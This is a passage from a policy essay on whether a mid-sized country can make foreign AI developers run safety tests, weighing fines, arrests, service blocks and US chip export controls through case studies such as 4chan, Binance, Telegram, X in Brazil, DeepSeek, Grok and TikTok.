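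Ofcom welcomed the ruling, but the judge also wrote that Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect from companies with no presence abroad. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they are "not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments", as quoted by Byrne (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. These remarks were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other judges, but they suggest that Ofcom would struggle to collect.

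In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. Companies had paid only two of eleven fines under the Act. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing (Tsai 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, relaying the political website Guido Fawkes). Ofcom had already counted 16 fines against six companies by March, so Dawes's figure of eleven may refer to companies rather than fines.

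Payment is a poor measure of whether a fine changed a company's behaviour. Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, told LBC that one company had complied without paying. In September, a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). Nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK now have age checks, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026). Byrne says that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is right, most of the others found it easier to comply or leave Britain than to fight.

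Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers stop dealing with a site that is still breaking the law, but it cannot do so over an unpaid fine alone. A site that ends its breach by blocking British visitors can therefore leave its fine unpaid without facing such an order, which is why Ofcom has suggested that Parliament change the rule (Griffiths 2026, in *Online Safety Act*).

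### BitMEX

American prosecutors have had far more success with cryptocurrency exchanges that claimed to be offshore. BitMEX, founded in 2014 and incorporated in the Seychelles, let customers bet on the price of bitcoin with borrowed money. It said it did not serve Americans, but prosecutors called this a sham. For years customers could open an account with just an email address, and Americans could disguise their location. BitMEX also had staff in New York and San Francisco.

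On 1 October 2020 prosecutors charged BitMEX's three founders, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed, and an early employee, Gregory Dwyer, with deliberately failing to set up an anti-money-laundering programme. American law required one because BitMEX served customers in the United States. Police arrested Reed in Massachusetts the same day. Delo and Hayes, who had been abroad, surrendered the following spring.

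BitMEX took deposits only in bitcoin, so closing bank accounts would not have put much pressure on it. The United States had more leverage over the founders, Hayes, Delo and Reed, two of whom were American citizens. All three pleaded guilty in 2022, agreed to pay $10 million each and received probation, with six months of home detention for Hayes. The company paid $100 million to settle civil cases in 2021. It pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025.

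The founders gave up their management roles within days of the charges, and BitMEX soon required every customer to prove their identity. The company had announced these checks in August 2020, before the charges but more than a year after news of an American investigation. The charges led it to bring the deadline forward. Prosecutors can't take full credit for the change, but the investigation probably had a lot to do with it.

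### Binance

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in China in 2017 and for years said it had no headquarters. But it depended on American customers. According to an American regulator's lawsuit, about 16% of its accounts in August 2020 belonged to people Binance had identified as being in the United States.

Binance also depended on dollars. A New York company, Paxos, issued a one-dollar digital token under Binance's name until New York's financial regulator ordered it to stop in February 2023. That month, Binance suspended dollar bank transfers for its international customers. After the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Binance in June, banks prepared to cut off its American affiliate, which stopped accepting dollar deposits.

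In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to failing to prevent money laundering, running an unlicensed money-transfer business and breaking sanctions. Its systems had matched American customers with customers in Iran in trades worth about $898 million. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, leave the American market completely and accept outside monitors for up to five years.

Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He resigned as chief executive, paid a $50 million fine and served four months in prison. He presumably preferred this to spending years avoiding arrest while his company lost access to banks.

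President Trump pardoned the BitMEX founders, Dwyer and the company in March 2025, apparently sparing BitMEX the second $100 million. He pardoned Zhao that October. The White House said the previous administration had waged a war on cryptocurrency, while critics pointed to Binance's dealings with a company linked to the Trump family. Zhao had already served his sentence and the exchanges had already changed, so the pardons undid little. But they may make other executives less afraid of prosecution, since a later government might pardon them too.

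### Pavel Durov's arrest

Telegram is based in Dubai and long had a reputation for ignoring police. On 24 August 2024 French police arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, when his private jet landed near Paris. Four days later judges placed Durov, a French citizen, under formal investigation. The suspected offences included refusing to give information to the authorities and complicity in crimes committed on Telegram. He had to post €5 million bail, report to the police twice a week and stay in France.

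On 23 September Durov announced that Telegram would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. The published policy had previously mentioned only terrorism suspects. Telegram's transparency reports show how many requests it granted in 2024:

| Country | Before the arrest | Later in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10 from January to June | 210 from July to September, 673 from October to December |
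| United States | 14 from January to September | 886 from October to December |

The American figure for January to September includes about five weeks after the arrest, but Telegram had only just announced the new policy.

Durov denied that much had changed. He said Telegram had been able to disclose criminals' data since 2018 and was already answering more than 2,000 requests a quarter in India. He attributed the rise in Europe to police starting to use the contact point that the Digital Services Act requires. This might explain part of the French increase, but American police don't use that law. The number of requests granted also depends on how many police send, and they probably sent more once they heard that Telegram was answering.

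The arrest probably caused the new policy, which came a month later, departed from what Telegram had published before and dealt with one of the offences under investigation. It is unclear from the figures how much of the later increase came from Telegram's greater willingness to help. The change was also easy, because Telegram only had to hand over data it already had, whereas C would be asking a developer to pay for tests and perhaps delay a model.

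### What made the difference

| | 4chan in the UK | BitMEX in the US | Binance in the US | Telegram in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local assets | None, it says | Offices and staff | An affiliate and large trading clients | None that mattered |
| Managers within reach | None pursued | One arrested, two surrendered | Founder came voluntarily | Founder arrested on arrival |
| Dependence on local finance | Little | Little | Heavy | Little |
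| Home-state cooperation | None so far | Little needed | Little needed | Not needed |
| Result | No payment, no known change | Paid, added identity checks | Paid, left the market | Shared more data with police |

In all three cases where the company changed its behavior, the state got hold of a senior manager. Local finance mattered a lot for Binance but not for BitMEX or Telegram. Four well-known cases can't prove a rule, especially since prosecutors tend to choose cases they can win. Still, Durov's arrest led Telegram to change within a month, whereas 4chan had ignored Ofcom for more than a year.

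Executives can respond by staying out of C. C could ask another country to arrest and extradite them, but extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Money laundering is a crime in most countries, but few, if any, make it a crime to train an AI model without independent tests. C would also need to make managers personally criminally liable for skipping the tests, rather than only fining the company.

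Arrest is a harsh response to a disagreement about safety testing. Durov could not leave France for months, although no court had convicted him. A government that wanted to control what chatbots say about it could use the same power and claim it was for safety. C would have a better case for arresting a manager who had lied about dangerous test results than one who had missed a deadline.

### Three kinds of developer

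Suppose C is a medium-sized country that has fined a developer for training a frontier model without the required tests. The table rates how much each point would help C.

| | Large US developer | Chinese developer | Small unknown developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local assets | Good if it has an office or large customers in C | Good for a big technology group, poor for a lab that only publishes weights | Poor |
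| Managers who travel | Good | Poor to fair | Unknown |
| Dependence on local finance | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Home-state cooperation | Poor at present | Poor | Possibly good, if C can find the home state |

C can probably collect a fine from the large American developer, which has too much business abroad to refuse payment as 4chan did, but C would struggle to make the fine large enough. Suppose skipping the tests saves the developer €400 million, C has a one in four chance of discovering it, and C then has an even chance of collecting. The fine would have to exceed €3.2 billion to make the tests the cheaper choice. A small market can hardly impose that, because the developer would leave rather than pay. C could also prosecute managers, who might fear prison more than a fine because the company can pay a fine for them. But the US government would probably object to their arrest, and C may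 not want that dispute.

The Chinese developer is harder to reach. A large group such as Alibaba has property and customers in many countries, but a laboratory that gives away its weights may earn nothing in C, and its managers may not travel there. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. China does not extradite its own citizens, and arresting one abroad can be risky. After Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at America's request in 2018, China detained two Canadians and held them for nearly three years.

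C may not know whom to fine when the developer is small. Ofcom has found that some website operators register companies where the authorities ask for very little information, and a small developer could do the same. If C identified the developer, the home state might be willing to help, since an obscure company has little influence in government. A small company probably couldn't afford a frontier training run, but it could take a published model, remove the safeguards and release the result under a false name.

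## Does blocking a foreign service change how it behaves?

A country that cannot collect a fine from a foreign developer can still make the developer's service hard to use by ordering companies within its own borders to block it. Because the order goes to domestic companies, the country's officials do not have to act on another state's territory.

### Why local companies obey

Internet providers can refuse to look up a service's address or to carry traffic to its servers. App stores (Apple's and Google's, for most phones) can stop offering the app in C, although installed copies usually keep working. Payment firms can stop processing subscriptions, which would hurt a developer that sells access but not one that offers a free chatbot.

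An internet provider needs a licence, has cables, staff and bank accounts in C that officials can reach, and loses very little when one foreign service disappears. The developer may have nothing in C except its users. If a developer ignored an order from the EU's AI Office to withdraw a model, officials would probably have to turn to local companies such as internet providers.

### X in Brazil

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, ordered X to block accounts that he linked to disinformation and attacks on democracy. X refused. On 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, saying the court had tried to hold its local representative personally responsible, according to Silicon UK's *Brazil Unfreezes Starlink, X Bank Accounts After Funds Transfer*. X did not name a new representative, and on 30 August Moraes suspended the platform. The telecoms regulator, Anatel,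 told internet providers to block it. X lost access to an estimated 20 to 40 million users, according to DW.

Moraes had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's company SpaceX, to secure payment of X's fines. Starlink, itself an internet provider, at first refused to block X, according to heise online's *Court lifts ban on X in Brazil*. It complied within days. On 11 September, Moraes had 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) transferred to the treasury from X's and Starlink's frozen accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024).

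Brazil now had that money, but X still had no representative there. A week later X began sending its traffic through Cloudflare, an American company that also carries many other websites. Providers could not block Cloudflare's addresses without cutting off those sites, so X worked again for many Brazilians. X said it had not meant to restore service. Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic from the rest, and Moraes added a fine of 5 million reais a day.

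By the end of September, X had blocked the accounts and named a representative, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). It also paid fines totaling 28.6 million reais, according to Brazil Reports' *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines* (2024). The suspension ended on 8 October.

The block probably did more than the frozen bank accounts to make X comply, since X held out after losing the money and gave in only after weeks offline. The new daily fine and the loss of users to rivals such as Bluesky added to the pressure. X restored its legal presence in Brazil and removed some user accounts, but as far as is known it did not change how its software chose which posts to show. Telegram gave in faster in 2022, within two days of a similar order from the same judge.

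Freezing Starlink's money is harder to defend than blocking X. Musk controlled both companies, but they had different shareholders, and Starlink had not broken the orders about X's accounts. C could put similar pressure on a developer that belongs to a large corporate group, for instance by freezing the money of the group's advertising business. This might work well, but it would give foreign companies a reason to keep their money out of C.

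### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

The chatbot of the Chinese developer DeepSeek became popular around the world in January 2025. It stored users' data in China, and privacy regulators in several countries objected. Three of them tried different measures:

| | Italy | South Korea | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2025 | 30 January | 15 February | 27 June |
| Measure | Order to stop handling Italians' data | Pause on new downloads | Request that Apple and Google block the app |
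| Could the recipient refuse? | Not lawfully | DeepSeek cooperated | Yes |
| Still available | Installed apps and website | Installed apps and website | Everything |
| Result | App left Italian stores | New privacy policy, downloads resumed on 28 April | Apple and Google refused |

The Italian regulator had asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, how it trained its system. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In its own statement, the regulator called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante, 2025). DeepSeek's argument was weak because people in Italy had been downloading its app from Italian stores.

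The app had disappeared from those stores the day before the order. Madhyamam's *Italy's watchdog blocks Chinese AI DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek removed it in response to the regulator's questions. The order itself had less effect. Longo found in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italians could still use the website and any copy of the app they already had.

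South Korea's regulator got more cooperation from DeepSeek. The company had recently appointed a representative there, and it paused downloads while it worked with officials, according to PBS NewsHour's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). About 1.2 million Koreans had used DeepSeek on their phones in one week of January. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without consent. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that four days later DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations. Users could now refuse to have their data sent to China and the United States, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*.

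DeepSeek may have cooperated in Korea because the regulator gave it a short list of changes and a quick way back into the app stores. The changes were also easy to make. They covered how DeepSeek handled users' data, not whether it tested its models for dangerous abilities.

In Germany, the Berlin regulator asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its app, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek refused. According to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, the regulator decided against a fine because it could not enforce one in China. Instead, it reported the app to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. The two companies would then have to decide whether to block the app (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

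Apple and Google both declined to remove the app. The regulator, Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, announced a complaint against their decisions in its *Jahresbericht 2025*, with a dispute settlement procedure as a possible next step. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether app stores should judge complex data protection disputes, and warns that an app might become illegal in one EU country and stay legal in another. That concern is fair, and Apple and Google also had little reason to remove a popular app without an order.

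A different Italian authority later obtained more from DeepSeek without blocking it. The AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law, opened an investigation in June 2025 because DeepSeek had not clearly warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek offered its first commitments in September, eight months after telling the privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy. It promised to translate its terms of use into Italian, according to the AGCM's published text. Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on hallucination risks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also agreed to show permanent warnings and to invest in technology that reduces false answers.

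The promise to invest in reducing false answers is binding, and it came closest to requiring a change to the model. But a developer can reduce false answers without retraining, for example by having the chatbot look things up, and an outsider would struggle to check how much the developer had spent.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). The Philippines followed, and Malaysia's regulator hired lawyers to take legal action.

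Within days of Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok, X announced that the chatbot would no longer edit photos of real people to show them undressed (Abo Marq, *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X's Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*, 2026). Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after X described "layered" measures against misuse, which officials would keep checking (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). xAI told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude pornography completely (The News International, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*).

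The blocks may have led xAI to act sooner, but they were not the only cause. Governments across Europe and Asia had condemned the images, and xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers in response to the wider outcry, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The EU opened an investigation in late January. European and American regulators could threaten far more of Musk's income than Indonesia and Malaysia could.

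xAI changed its product and kept its corporate structure. It could make the change with filters on what users ask for and what Grok produces, and there is no sign that it retrained the model. The Irish case over Grok's training data had at least limited what went into the model, whereas these blocks concerned only what came out.

### The forced sale of TikTok

In April 2024 the United States passed a law to block TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Congress feared that China's government could collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. From 19 January 2025 it would be illegal to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States while ByteDance controlled it. App stores and hosting companies that disobeyed faced fines of up to $5,000 per American user. TikTok had about 200 million American users, so the fines could in theory reach around $1 trillion, which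 gave Apple and Google a strong reason to obey.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline the following night and returned within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Trump then extended the deadline several times. The companies that kept TikTok running relied on the government's assurance that it would not punish them.

Under a deal ByteDance completed on 22 January 2026, a new company with mostly American owners took over data security and content moderation for TikTok's American app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, making it the largest single shareholder, and TikTok's existing American companies kept the advertising and shopping business, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). It was still unclear who owned the algorithm that chooses videos. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance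 could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, notes that the arrangement looks much like one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

The law clearly changed TikTok's corporate structure, though less than a full sale would have. It also affected training, because the deal called for the new company to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, with Oracle, the American cloud company, supervising. This is the only case here that led a company to agree to retraining.

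Companies can afford a separate American version of a recommendation algorithm because it learns from what people watch and they update such algorithms all the time, but they can't afford a second frontier training run for one country. The United States also had leverage that C lacks, because it has a huge market and was in trade talks with China. Both governments had to approve the deal (So, 2026, *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*).

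India banned TikTok in June 2020, after a deadly clash on its border with China. The app had about 200 million users in India at the time. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did not sell the Indian business or create a local version under Indian control, and in early 2021 it laid off most of its staff there. India had not set clear conditions for the app's return, so ByteDance had little to gain by changing anything.

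### The cost to the country that blocks

A block hurts local users immediately, while the developer may hardly notice. When Brazil blocked X, Brazilians lost a place where politicians and journalists published news. TikTok's American users included about 7.5 million businesses, according to iClarified's *TikTok Finalizes U.S. Joint Venture to Secure App's Operations* (2026). Blocking a frontier model would break any local software built on it. The state could give users time to switch to another model, but the delay would weaken the threat.

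People can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. Moraes threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used one to reach X. This was a harsh way to put pressure on the site's owner, since the fines would fall on ordinary users. He had also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that requirement the same day.

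VPNs matter less if C wants to put pressure on a developer than if it wants to keep a dangerous model away from criminals. Most people won't bother with a VPN, so the developer still loses most of its customers in C. But someone planning an attack on a hospital will probably use one, so a block would mainly stop law-abiding users.

A small market has as little influence through blocking as it does through conditions on sales, because the developer can lose only what it earns in C, even if every provider obeys the block and nobody uses a VPN.

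### Open weights

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. Italy's order did not stop anyone there from running a copy on their own computer or using one hosted by an American company. This did not matter much to the privacy regulators, because a person who runs the model at home sends no prompts to China. But a copy at home may lack the filters on DeepSeek's own service, so it could be more dangerous than the app the regulators objected to.

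In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models were still widely available in the country. Agencies that want to comply may still have trouble, because a supplier can modify a DeepSeek model and sell it under another name.

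C could go further and order websites to hide the files from visitors in C, or forbid local cloud companies from running them. That would limit open commercial use but would not remove copies people had already saved. C could look for those only by searching private computers.

A block also puts little pressure on a developer that gives its weights away, because the developer earns little or nothing from the downloads. C could threaten to block the developer's paid service or its next model, if it has any customers in C. To stop an untested model from spreading as a download, C would have to influence the developer before it publishes the weights, when there may not yet be any service in C to block.

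## Can control of chips and cloud computing reach training abroad?

A state that supplies the chips can act before a training run starts, which a state that only buys the finished model cannot do. Since 2022, the United States has used its position as a supplier to limit the computing power of Chinese companies through export controls, laws that require a government licence before a good, technology or service goes to foreign places or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence.

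### A chip made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, makes an AI chip for a data centre company in Brazil. A Taiwanese firm designed the chip, and it will never enter the United States. BIS can still require a licence under the foreign direct product rule, which puts some foreign goods under American law because American technology helped to make them. The reasoning has four steps:

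1. The chip has to be of a controlled type. For AI chips this depends mainly on processing speed.
2. The chip has to come from American technology. It is enough that the factory relies on a major machine that American technology or software helped to create. TSMC's tools include American-made parts, according to TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, so its advanced chips qualify.
3. The chip has to be going somewhere the rule covers. For advanced AI chips that is now the whole world, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
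4. The chip is now under American export law, but it needs a licence only if the destination, the buyer or the planned use requires one. Since 19 November 2026 Brazil has been a listed destination, so TSMC needs permission unless the buyer has an American parent company.

American law still applies to the chip after the sale, so the Brazilian company may need another licence to pass it on, even to someone else in Brazil.

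TSMC has good reason to obey, because BIS could stop American suppliers from selling it machines, spare parts and software. BIS would give those orders in the United States, so it would not need to send officials to Taiwan.

The legal basis is less secure. The factory is outside the United States and TSMC is not an American company, so the United States bases its claim to jurisdiction on the use of American technology. The Reagan administration made a similar claim in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American designs. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality. Britain and France ordered companies to deliver anyway, and the United States withdrew the measure within five months. Today the American government justifies its chip rules mostly on national security grounds, which fit the principle of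 protecting the state better than the effects doctrine.

### From exported chips to rented ones

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, responded with the A800 and H800, slightly weaker versions that stayed within the limits (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. BIS also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau*, 2026).

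In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

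Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not import. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, placed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, notes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that such rentals were generally legal if the chips' owner was not Chinese.

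BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, targets that arrangement. It requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS decides each application individually. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for recommending products or posts.

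The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick. If each H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would need just over a year to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. A frontier run would therefore far exceed the BIS threshold. BIS also adds up the chips in data centres that work as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a run between sites.

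BIS has a weaker legal case when a data centre already has its chips and then accepts a Chinese customer, because export law normally covers the movement of goods and here no goods move. BIS says the owner needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's related statements about older arrangements "contestable". The House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the rental loophole, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

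The rule also puts pressure on governments. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures.

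### Evidence that the controls work

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of one of China's largest data centres. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and combined that with records of chip sales. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States.

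China has enough electricity and buildings but lacks chips. It has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei can use in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

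Some of the gap would exist without the controls, because Nvidia had a long lead before 2022. China has also made its own shortage worse by restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 chip after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025.

Developers' schedules are more direct evidence. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, normally releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said this could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, though partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 further,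 into 2027. These forecasts came from unnamed insiders a week after the rule took effect, so they are better evidence of the companies' fears than of the rule's effects.

### Smuggling and fines

A licence rule governs sales, and BIS has no routine way to check where a chip goes afterwards. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power. Known allegations account for nearly 300,000, and most of the uncertainty is about the number of undiscovered cases.

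According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist put the figure at about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from them, so the two estimates are not independent. Customs records provide a separate check. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Grunewald believes smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

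Nvidia disagrees and calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia would benefit from fewer restrictions, but the Megaspeed case is a reason for some caution about the high estimates. Nvidia at first failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, then said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

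American prosecutors are catching some of the people involved, but usually late. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged scheme to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, notes that investigators reconstruct such routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

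BIS has had more success with large companies, including foreign ones:

| Company | Year | Goods | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 2023 | Over $1.1 billion of disk drives for Huawei | $300 million |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | About $126 million of chipmaking equipment for SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker | $252 million |
| Bosch | 2026 | About $72 million of phone sensors and software for Huawei | $36 million |

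According to BIS (2026), the German company Bosch shipped the goods from outside the United States, and they came under American law only because of the foreign direct product rule. Applied Materials, an American company, assembled and tested equipment abroad, but Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty* notes that BIS did not accept that this avoided its jurisdiction.

These companies risk an export ban as well as a fine. BIS suspended an order that would bar Applied Materials from exporting, and can activate it if the company breaks the settlement. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls such a ban "effectively the death penalty" for a company that depends on exports. Britain had no comparable privilege to withdraw from 4chan.

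Even so, the rules failed in the largest known case of chip production for Huawei. TSMC made almost 3 million chips to a design ordered by Sophgo, a little-known Chinese company, and Lennart Heim thinks they probably went to Huawei. In 2025 TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*, but a penalty would not recover the chips.

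### Chinese models and Chinese chips

Chinese developers have continued to release strong models while the chip controls have been in force. Everlyn and colleagues put China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with more efficient methods and distillation.

Kimi K3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were crucial to Moonshot's development of the model, according to KIberblick's summary of a report by The Information. Moonshot had found a gap in the controls that the November rule is meant to close.

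A better counterexample would be a frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If so, the controls can slow a large Chinese developer but can no longer stop it training a very large model.

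Outside China, buyers still have few alternatives to American technology. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For the next few years, therefore, the United States will have more control over a training run in Brazil or Abu Dhabi than over one in Inner Mongolia.

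### Denying chips is different from requiring tests

None of these rules requires a developer to test a model. If BIS saw a security risk, it would refuse chips even to a Chinese laboratory that had run every test C might require, while an American company could train in Malaysia without running any. The November rule is meant to keep computing power from uses such as weapons development and cyber-espionage, and it sorts developers mainly by nationality.

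A delay can still improve safety if somebody uses the time, for example to develop better tests or protect hospitals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that export controls are one of the few tools that can prevent a dangerous build-up of computing power. But a developer that is short of chips may use fewer of them for testing, and a company that expects to be denied access whatever it does has no reason to follow anyone's safety rules.

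To enforce a safety rule, the government would have to offer chips to those who comply. BIS already attaches conditions to some licences. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 it began to review applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before shipment, but it does not test any AI model. According to BIS, the buyer must screen people who use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

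The withdrawn 2025 rule went further in principle, because it would have given the best chips to destinations and companies "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

BIS could build on this by licensing chips for a data centre in B on condition that the centre hosts no training run above 10^26 FLOP unless independent testers examine the model during the run. The centre would also have to keep records and admit inspectors. If it broke these conditions, it would get no more chips, and because AI chips become outdated within a few years, it would eventually be unable to compete in hosting frontier training. This arrangement would be close to the law C wants, and it would work even if the developer had no customers in C.

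BIS would struggle to check compliance. Ansari notes that export controls depend on being able to verify how buyers use chips and to detect diversion, but don't themselves provide a way to do either. Nvidia has developed software that can verify a chip's location, but not whether a developer has tested its model. To check that, BIS would need people or software inside the data centre.

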